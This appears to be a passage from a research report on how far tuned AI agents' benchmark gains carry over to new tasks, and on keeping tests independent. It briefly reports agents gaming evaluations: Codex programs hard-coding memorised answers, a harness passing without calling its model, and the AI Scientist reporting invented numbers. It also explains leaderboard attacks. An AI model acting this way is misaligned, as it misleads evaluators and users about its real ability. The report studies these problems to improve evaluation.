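Developers tune most agents more than once, as users report new failures. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, imitated this with hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Three systems each spent 200 attempts tuning the same agent on 12 tasks. The researchers tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. Each system then spent another 200 attempts tuning on all 22.

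Their transfer score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 that the systems had already tuned on. Subtracting those gives the score on the new tasks alone:

| Agent | 12 search tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 after more tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, gained 8 points on the tasks it had seen and lost 15 on new ones. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it consisted of lessons about particular tasks. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished, and these carried over well, but its second round of tuning made the agent worse.

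RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, credit this rule for the system's results. RELAI-VCL had the best score at every stage they report, but Meta-Harness was ahead by one attempt out of 20 on the new tasks alone. They ran each system through the two phases once. GEPA's result is a believable example of overfitting, since the prompt contains task-specific text, but the study is too small to rank RELAI-VCL and Meta-Harness.

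In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues used the same loop to improve an ordinary program instead of a harness. The program has to use a faulty automatic transcript to work out which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour, starting from a program that did nothing. The score is the sum of several error rates, so lower is better, and the starting program scores 2.0.

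In the first study, the agents tuned their programs on the same 258 recordings used to score them, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude 0.078. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, including the answer to one garbled transcript, while Claude's contained none.

For the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings for testing, removed the answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the test and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which was responsible.

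Based on the first study, the researchers expected that Codex's solutions would not transfer. But Codex identified and divided up the verses in new recordings better than Claude did, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. The researchers had also formally predicted that Codex would show the larger gap between training and test scores, and it did, with 0.231 against Claude's 0.052. However, most of Codex's gap came from one program accepting a recording that wasn't recitation, which added 0.5 to its error. The test included only two such recordings. Without that mistake, the gaps are about 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

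The gap between search and test scores measures how misleading the search score is, and it can be large even when tuning has helped. Codex spent many experiments pushing its training error towards zero, which neither helped nor harmed its results on new recordings. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it has since replaced in a real application. That comparison overstates the improvement, because 0.5 of the old software's error again comes from one wrongly accepted recording, and because Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the winner by its test score. Even so, a program built entirely by optimising a metric was clearly better than the old software on new recordings.

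### Gains that partly carry over

AutoSaddler gives the strongest evidence of transfer, because Park and colleagues separated the tasks by group instead of splitting them at random. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tuned their system on tasks from one software project, validated it on two others and tested it on three more. The score rose from 37.3% to 46.9%. On 40 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 40% to 50%. The GAIA2 harness, tuned with Claude Opus 4.6, also improved results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points.

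GEPA and Meta-Harness did much worse in the same tests. On GAIA2 they gained 1.6 and 0.2 points respectively, and on SWE-Bench Pro Meta-Harness scored two points below the starting harness. Park and colleagues ran these rival systems themselves, so the comparison calls for some caution. Most of their results come from a single search. When they repeated the GAIA2 search, the gain was 5.6 points instead of 9.0, which suggests that luck in the search matters about as much as the choice of benchmark.

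*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores diagnoses of past attempts and uses the relevant ones to adjust the harness for each new task. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, the system raised the success rate from 72.2% to 80.6%, a difference of one and a half tasks. The same harness improved the results of six other models by 3.8 to 23.3 points. On six benchmarks not used in the system's search, it raised three scores by three to six points and left the other three almost unchanged, two of them because they were already at or near the maximum.

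Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and describe the results as point estimates. Extra computation may also explain some of the gain. Their agent read 14.2 million tokens of input on the 18 tasks, while the Codex agent they compared it with read 8.2 million. Their agent still cost less to run because stored text is cheap to read again, but the lower cost does not show that it used less computation.

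*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a gain shrinking as tasks become less like those used for tuning. Li and colleagues tuned the Claude Code harness for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on three tasks in which an agent speeds up computer systems. After only four rounds, the optimiser had settled on general advice: find out what the grader rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls and restore the best version before finishing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.12 on the three tuning tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same family. It rose by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the harness, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. Li and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they tuned the harness on only three tasks.

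The starting harness matters at least as much as the distance. Ursekar and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each search achieved:

*g* = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A large gain may mainly reflect a poor starting harness. On Terminal-Bench, the average *g* was 0.309 from a starting harness that could do nothing, 0.132 from a simple one that scored 24%, and 0.019 (about one percentage point) from OpenCode, an established open-source harness that scored 38%. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, *g* also fell as the starting harness improved, from 0.310 to 0.023. In the main experiment, which used weak starting harnesses, the best combination of optimiser and coding tool brought the Terminal-Bench agent to about 45% on average, while one of the ready-made harnesses scored 61% without tuning.

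Ding and colleagues describe RRSI, a method by Xia and colleagues that aims to reduce overfitting and improve transfer by applying regularisation to harness optimisation. In statistics, regularisation means restricting a model so that it cannot fit every peculiarity of its data. RRSI applies such restrictions both when the optimiser proposes edits and when the system chooses among them.

### What each study held out

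Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as a new task.

| Study | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 34 other tasks from the same benchmark | No average gain |
| Ding and colleagues | Other tasks from the same benchmarks, some of new types | Usually smaller than the search gain, sometimes negative |
| Ursekar and colleagues | Other tasks from the same benchmarks, then two other models | Gains from weak starting harnesses, partly kept with other models |
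| Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi | 10 tasks with longer time limits | From 15 points worse to 20 points better |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues | 107 other recordings | Large gains over an empty program |
| Park and colleagues | Other software projects or task groups | 9 to 10 points better |
| Huang and colleagues | 18 tasks, then other benchmarks and models | 8 points better, then mixed |
| Li and colleagues | Other tasks of the same family, another model, other families | Half the search gain, then a quarter, then none |

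AutoSaddler did better than AHE even though its test tasks came from other projects, so distance can't be the only factor. Its validation tasks also came from other projects, which may be why its selection worked. An edit that exploited a quirk of one project would not have raised the score on another. In LiveMath, where the validation questions shared the quirk, selection hardly helped. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by running one system with both kinds of validation set.

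Tuned agents can keep a useful gain on new tasks, so the gains are not all overfitting. But the search score is a poor predictor of the size of that gain, and the studies differ too much to average their results into a single estimate of how much of the gain is lost on new tasks.

### An experiment that would settle the size of the effect

The quantity to measure is the share of the gain that survives on new tasks, after allowing for extra computation:

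share = [*S*test(*Ĥ*) − *S*test(*H*₀ with extra computation)] / [*S*search(*Ĥ*) − *S*search(*H*₀ with extra computation)]

A share of 1 means the whole gain carries over, and a share of 0 means none does. If the search gain is too small to measure, the ratio will be mostly noise, as it would be for AHE's two-point gain on Terminal-Bench.

The experiment should start from a harness that developers already use, because a bad one is too easy to improve. Each optimisation system should run about ten times, because two AutoSaddler searches on the same benchmark gave gains of 9.0 and 5.6 points. The researchers should then test every final harness on new tasks from the same benchmark, on tasks from other projects, and on tasks that other people wrote later and grade with their own software. They should test each harness with and without its detected shortcuts. People with no stake in any of the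 systems should run the comparison.

The test sets need to be much larger than the 10 to 40 Terminal-Bench tasks that these studies held out. Suppose two harnesses give different outcomes on a share *q* of the tasks, and the true gain is *d*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.8 × *q* / *d*²

tasks. Liu and Han found that switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks. With *q* = 0.13 and a gain of five points, *n* is about 400. With 34 tasks and one attempt at each, the outcome would change on only four or five tasks, which is too few to detect a gain reliably even if every change were an improvement.

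A share near 1 on all three sets would support the view that building against a known metric does little harm. If the share were low even on new tasks from the same benchmark, the main problem would be the tuning and selection that inflate developers' own scores. If the gain held on other projects but vanished under other people's graders, that would point to the test infrastructure. Testing ten searches with one system, with and without shortcuts, on three sets of 400 tasks would take about 31,000 attempts, including five extra tries per task for the starting harness. That is about half the number *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used to measure noise alone.

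## Do held-out tests stay independent?

Many early agent benchmarks had no held-out test to keep independent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined 17 of these benchmarks and found that 7 had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. They judged only 5 to have a suitable held-out set, even though they gave credit for a plan to create one.

Their standard depends on how general a claim the benchmark is meant to support. The broader the claim, the more the held-out tasks must differ from the ones developers can see:

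| What the benchmark should measure | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so or planned to |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed kind of problem, such as grade-school mathematics | Other problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may be redesigned | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
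| Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

An agent called STeP scored 35.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. This put it first on the leaderboard, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This fails if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on sites the developers never saw. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse the developers of cheating, because the developers had set out to solve a known list of tasks. But the score would have misled someone choosing an agent for general web work, and WebArena had no unseen tasks to check it against.

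Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that benchmark makers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one test without them is easier than inspecting every agent for them. At the time, people mostly wrote such shortcuts by hand. Software now writes them too, as with the ALFWorld harness that never called its model.

### Hidden answers, private tasks and new tasks

The simplest protection is to publish the questions and withhold the answers, as Kaggle does. Nobody can then copy the answers into an agent, but every score still reveals a little about them. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated a version of the coin-flipping attack described earlier on 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The attacker doesn't need to know which questions count. After 500 random submissions, the attacker's final answer sheet should score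 about 58% on the public questions but only 50% on the other 8,000. A developer can also work out the hidden answers directly, or pay experts to do it.

Keeping the questions private as well prevents this, as long as the developer never receives them. But most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an outside evaluator normally has to send the questions there. Contracts can forbid the developer from storing them, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may still end up in later training data by accident. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

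Newly written tasks protect against contamination only until later models train on newer material, and published work may already contain the answer to a new question. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one problem in an unpublished set of very hard mathematics problems. It apparently did so by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

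### Limits on submissions, and leaderboards that reveal less

An organiser can also restrict how much developers learn from each test. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit, which slows the coin-flipping attack but doesn't stop a team from opening extra accounts. Kaggle also rounds its scores, but only to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. That threshold is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples and about 11 points for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Rounding scores to the nearest 11 points would leave most entries on such a leaderboard tied.

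Hardt describes a more careful method, the reusable holdout, developed with Dwork and others. The developer may use the search set freely, but only a program can read the held-out set. For agents, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a version of the agent, and the program calculates its average score on both sets.
2. The program compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as four points, to which it has added a little random noise.
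3. If the gap is below the threshold, the program returns the search score. The developer learns only that this version has not noticeably overfitted.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the program returns the held-out score with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The reusable holdout adds noise that limits how much any single held-out example can influence what the developer sees, a property called differential privacy. In a simulation with 10,000 held-out examples and random labels, ordinary reuse made a worthless classifier appear 63% accurate, while the reusable holdout prevented the overfitting. According to Hardt, the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples.

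Agent benchmarks are too small to benefit much. If an agent's true success rate is 60% on both 100 search tasks and 100 held-out tasks, its two scores will differ by more than four points more than half the time by chance alone. The program would keep reporting overfitting where there was none, and would soon use up its budget.

The Ladder, mentioned earlier as an explanation for the good record of image benchmarks, was designed for leaderboards. It needs no search set:

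1. The organiser chooses a minimum improvement *η*, say two percentage points.
2. When an entrant submits, the organiser calculates the error rate on the hidden test.
3. If this is lower than the entrant's best published error rate by more than *η*, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure, and the entrant can't tell whether the new version was slightly better or much worse.

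An error rate can fall by two points only about 50 times before it reaches zero, so the entrant sees at most about 50 new numbers, even after thousands of submissions. The earlier guarantee for adaptive reuse was so weak because past results could have shaped the final entry in so many ways, and the Ladder greatly reduces that number. Suppose a test has 10,000 examples and the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If entrants learn after each submission whether it beat the last one, the earlier counting argument gives a guaranteed margin of error that grows from 19 points to 59. Under the Ladder, with the best choice of *η*, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a margin that grows from 16 points to 17. These are worst cases, and the errors in their simulated attack were much smaller.

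They also give a version in which nobody has to choose *η*. A new entry must beat the old one by one standard error of the difference between them:

minimum improvement = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, across the test examples, of the difference between the two entries' errors. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition under this rule, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the rule does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the contest needed the rule.

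Extra accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds randomness to the method, which reduces the worst-case error from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4.

The main drawback for agents is lost information. If two versions of an agent differ in outcome on 13% of 89 tasks, the Ladder's minimum improvement for reporting a new score is about 3.8 points, so a new version must solve four more tasks before its developer sees any progress. The Ladder also assumes that developers see only the published score, so an organiser would have to run the agents and keep the transcripts private. That would make faults in the test harder to find, since an outsider found the grading errors on the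 HAL leaderboard through published records. As a compromise, the organiser could publish all the records when it retires the test.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to try to repair an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly graded. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the slowdown.

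OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests used a function called "get_annotation" that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair with any other function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one task's tests covered three issues, only one of which was in the description. A further 5.1% had other problems.

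The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no agent could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

OpenAI found convincing evidence that some models had already seen some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini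 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples instead of a count, so nobody can calculate how much the exposure affected scores.

Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but the two effects also interact. On a task with an unstated requirement, a model that has memorized the original repair may pass while an equally able model that was not trained on it fails. Faulty tasks therefore reward memorization most, and they make up a growing share of the points still to be gained as models solve the other tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model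 could reproduce a complete repair.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the tests examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate could be too low, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

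The high score is surprising when so many tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes. But the agents gave this as the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. By either count, the model passed dozens of tasks with some other fault, such as a requirement missing from the description. It may have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the repair, but the audit doesn't show which.

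The two audits quantify the faulty tasks in both benchmarks, but they establish only that contamination occurred in both and seemed worse in the older one. They also can't show how much of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro came from tuning to its public tasks, since models improved greatly at programming over the same period. SWE-bench Pro also has tasks from private code, and a much smaller rise on those would suggest contamination or tuning.

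Changing benchmarks reduced the contamination but not the faults in the tasks, because both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Programmers on these projects write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues that the task description leaves out. They don't design the tests to accept every correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

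### Who holds the answers to FrontierMath

Private test tasks are expensive to write, and the organisations most willing to pay for them are often the ones being tested. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

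Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A company that kept such a promise could still reuse the problems adaptively, for example by testing ten versions of a model on them and releasing the best one. Nothing in Epoch AI's statements suggests that OpenAI did this, but an outsider would have no way to find out.

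The held-back problems allow a partial check. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 questions in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest, with their solutions. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups:

| | Problems with solutions that OpenAI had | Problems with solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
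| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If access had helped, the model should have done better on the problems in the left-hand column. It did better on them in Tiers 1–3 but much worse in Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The margin of error for Tiers 1–3 is about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with no advantage or with a 20-point one. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on the hidden part of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a model from Anthropic, which has no access, led the rankings in June 2026. None of this suggests a large benefit from access, but 53 and 20 problems are too few to rule out a moderate one.

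Keeping the problems secret did not ensure that they were correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revised set released in June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the total. Specialists had written and checked these problems for the benchmark, so careful authorship alone doesn't prevent the kind of flaws found in SWE-bench.

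OpenAI has also published FrontierMath scores from tests it ran without Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* warns that these scores may differ from Epoch AI's because OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems. So scores published under the same benchmark name can come from either a held-out test or a developer's own test.

A public body can hold the test instead. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. This requires developers to hand over their models, which companies rarely do with their most valuable ones.

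### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which neither Google nor the evaluators had to hand anything over to the other. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on two sets of private prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test and graded the answers. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test, on harmful content specific to Singapore.

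In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the coordinating software, reports that Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used similar software in a 2024 trial, but only with a public model and public data, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

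Both sides sent their material to a secure enclave, a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
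2. Each side asks for a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any grading code, all over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but those parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
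5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because Gemini depends on Google's own software and rewriting it to use only open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its published source, because building it requires private keys. In addition, a Google service checks and signs the report on what the enclave is running.

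These gaps matter more because the enclave ran on Google's cloud. The case for the enclave's security is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire to read the data, and most customers can assume the cloud company has little reason to. But in the pilot, Google had also developed the model being tested. An enclave at another cloud company, with someone else checking the signatures, would give better protection. The pilot's arrangement still makes it much harder for test prompts to slip into training data by accident, which is probably more common than deliberate collusion.

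Even with perfect encryption, evaluators who can't see the weights need other evidence that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. They could send the same non-secret prompts to both and compare the answers. An agent that needs websites or outside tools would be harder to test in an environment designed to let nothing out. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles, not computing costs, and this could limit how often anyone repeats the exercise.

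Double-blind testing keeps the developer from learning the questions, but a developer who sees the total score for each successive version can still reuse the test adaptively. An evaluator could limit this by combining the enclave with the Ladder or by running each private set only once. The enclave also doesn't improve the tasks, so a prompt set with the error rate of the first FrontierMath would still give misleading scores.

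### What a test built like the search set can establish

If a developer keeps a held-out set secret and uses it only once, but the same people wrote it from the same sources as the search set, a gain on that test is good evidence that the agent did not merely memorise the search tasks or get lucky in selection. It also supports predictions about further tasks written in the same way. It can't show that the agent will do well on tasks that other people write, because an agent that exploits a pattern shared by the two sets will gain points on both, as happened with the tell-tale answer option in LiveMath. By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, such a test supports a narrow claim about one kind of problem but not a claim about software engineering or web browsing in general.

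To show that a test has stayed independent, its keeper needs a record of who has seen the tasks, the answers and the results, and how many times each developer has run it. The record makes independence plausible, but only a new test can measure it. Let *H*₀ be the agent as it was before its developers learned anything from the held-out test, and *Ĥ* the agent they have now. An evaluator runs both on the old held-out test and on a new one, and calculates

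*D* = [*S*old(*Ĥ*) − *S*old(*H*₀)] − [*S*new(*Ĥ*) − *S*new(*H*₀)]

*D* is the gain on the old test minus the gain on the new one. Comparing gains instead of scores largely removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the tests, as when Recht and colleagues compared early and late image models, though a test that is far too easy or too hard would still distort the result. If the old test has stayed independent, *D* should be close to zero. If each test has 400 tasks and the two agents' outcomes differ on 13% of them, the margin of error for *D* is about five percentage points.

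The evaluator learns most by building two new tests. The first should follow the old method exactly, with the same kind of authors, sources and grader. If the gain shrinks on that test, the developers have probably learned too much about the old tasks, through leaks or repeated scores. Other people should write the second test from different material and grade it with their own software. If the gain shrinks only on the second test, the developers have fitted the agent to the way the old test's authors write and grade tasks, without learning too much about the tasks themselves.

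## What do independent replication and adversarial testing find?

Writing a new benchmark is a thorough way to check a score, but few outsiders have the resources to do it. In less demanding checks, testers reuse part of the developer's work and replace the rest, and they can detect errors only in the parts they replace or deliberately attack.

| Outside check | What the outsider keeps | What it can detect |
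|---|---|---|
| Rescoring saved logs | The finished runs | Errors in grading and arithmetic |
| Rerunning the developer's code | The agent, tasks and grader | Lucky runs and unreported settings |
| Rebuilding the agent or grader from its description | The tasks and the description | Results that depend on details missing from the description |
| Testing on new tasks | The agent | Overfitting and contamination |
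| Searching for undeserved passes | The tasks and grader | Ways to score without the ability under test |

Passing a check near the top of the table is weak evidence about errors further down. If an agent has memorised the test answers, rescoring its logs and rerunning its code will both confirm its score.

Outsiders often lack the materials for even the less demanding checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or records of runs for only 38%. Without these, an outsider who gets a different result can't easily tell whether chance or a real error caused the difference.

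### A second scorer by the same assistant

Researchers can rescore saved logs with a rebuilt scorer without running the agents again. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, did this in November 2026 after testing 15 models on 24 kinds of everyday, office and technical task. Their original scoring code had marked 1,080 attempts on whether the agent reached the goal, followed the rules and supported its report with evidence. Two of the people running the tests were supposed to write a second scorer from the task descriptions. They had not done so by the end of the runs, so the coordinator gave the job to Claude Code, the AI coding assistant that had helped write the original scoring code.

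The two scorers agreed on all 1,080 goal outcomes and disagreed on 12 of the other marks. In nine of these, the new scorer misread the task description. In the other three, the original scorer was too lenient, and correcting it lowered one model's evidence score from 23 to 22 out of 24 tasks.

This is good evidence against programming slips, but it can't exclude a shared misreading. Suppose the original scorer marks a share *e* of attempts wrongly, and the second scorer repeats a share *c* of those mistakes. The share of attempts on which the comparison reveals a mistake by the original scorer is then

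*e* × (1 − *c*)

If *c* is close to 1, the scorers can agree on nearly every attempt however large *e* is. An assistant that once took "refund the order" to exclude delivery charges may well read it the same way again. Before the comparison, the assistant had also seen how many attempts passed in each task family, one of the original scores and some of the reference answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues disclose all of this and describe the exercise as a separate implementation check, not an external replication. A more independent check would use a scorer written by someone who did not work on the first, and a sample of attempts graded by hand.

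Using a grader from another company can change scores substantially. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. A language model audited the 135 papers for integrity and passed 21. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with a different company's model, using the same instructions and marking scheme. The new grader ranked the agents' developers in the same order but passed twice as many of the 30 papers as the first had. This resembles Hardt's finding that rankings hold up better than absolute scores, although 30 papers are too few to establish the pattern for the whole benchmark.

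Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. Outsiders who rescore logs therefore have to check which run produced each number, which they can do only if the developer has kept separate records of each run.

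### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

In 2024, Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the code, and turns the results into a paper. The same team also built an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers by a leading conference's guidelines, and used it to judge the system's papers.

The makers tested the reviewer on 500 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. As *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports, its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14. This comparison favours the machine, because an average of several scores contains less noise than a single score. If two reviewers correlate at *r*, one reviewer should correlate with the average of *k* others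 at

*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.14 and three other reviewers, this is about 0.21. By this measure the automated reviewer was roughly as good as a human one, but that is a low standard because human reviewers agreed so little with each other.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system's first version on work its makers had not prepared for. They gave it two starting ideas, the goal of saving energy and a simple program that recommends films. The system added ten ideas and labelled all 12 as new, although several were well-known techniques.

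Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. In another, the system planned to compare four settings but used only one, and it reported that its method was better than the standard method, which it had not rerun. The system wrote papers about the seven experiments that ran, and four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Beel and colleagues still thought it remarkable that a complete paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work.

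The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, so it was not simply biased towards its own makers' system. But it failed to detect the most serious faults, including missing sections and flawed results. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. It recommended rejecting nine and accepting one, which the human reviewers had rejected.

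This evaluation used one language model (GPT-4o), one small dataset and one starting program. It is good evidence that the first version was unreliable outside its makers' own examples, but we can't infer much from it about systems built on the far stronger models of late 2026.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, which writes its own starting code and tries many experiments in parallel. With the organisers' permission, the makers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The makers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

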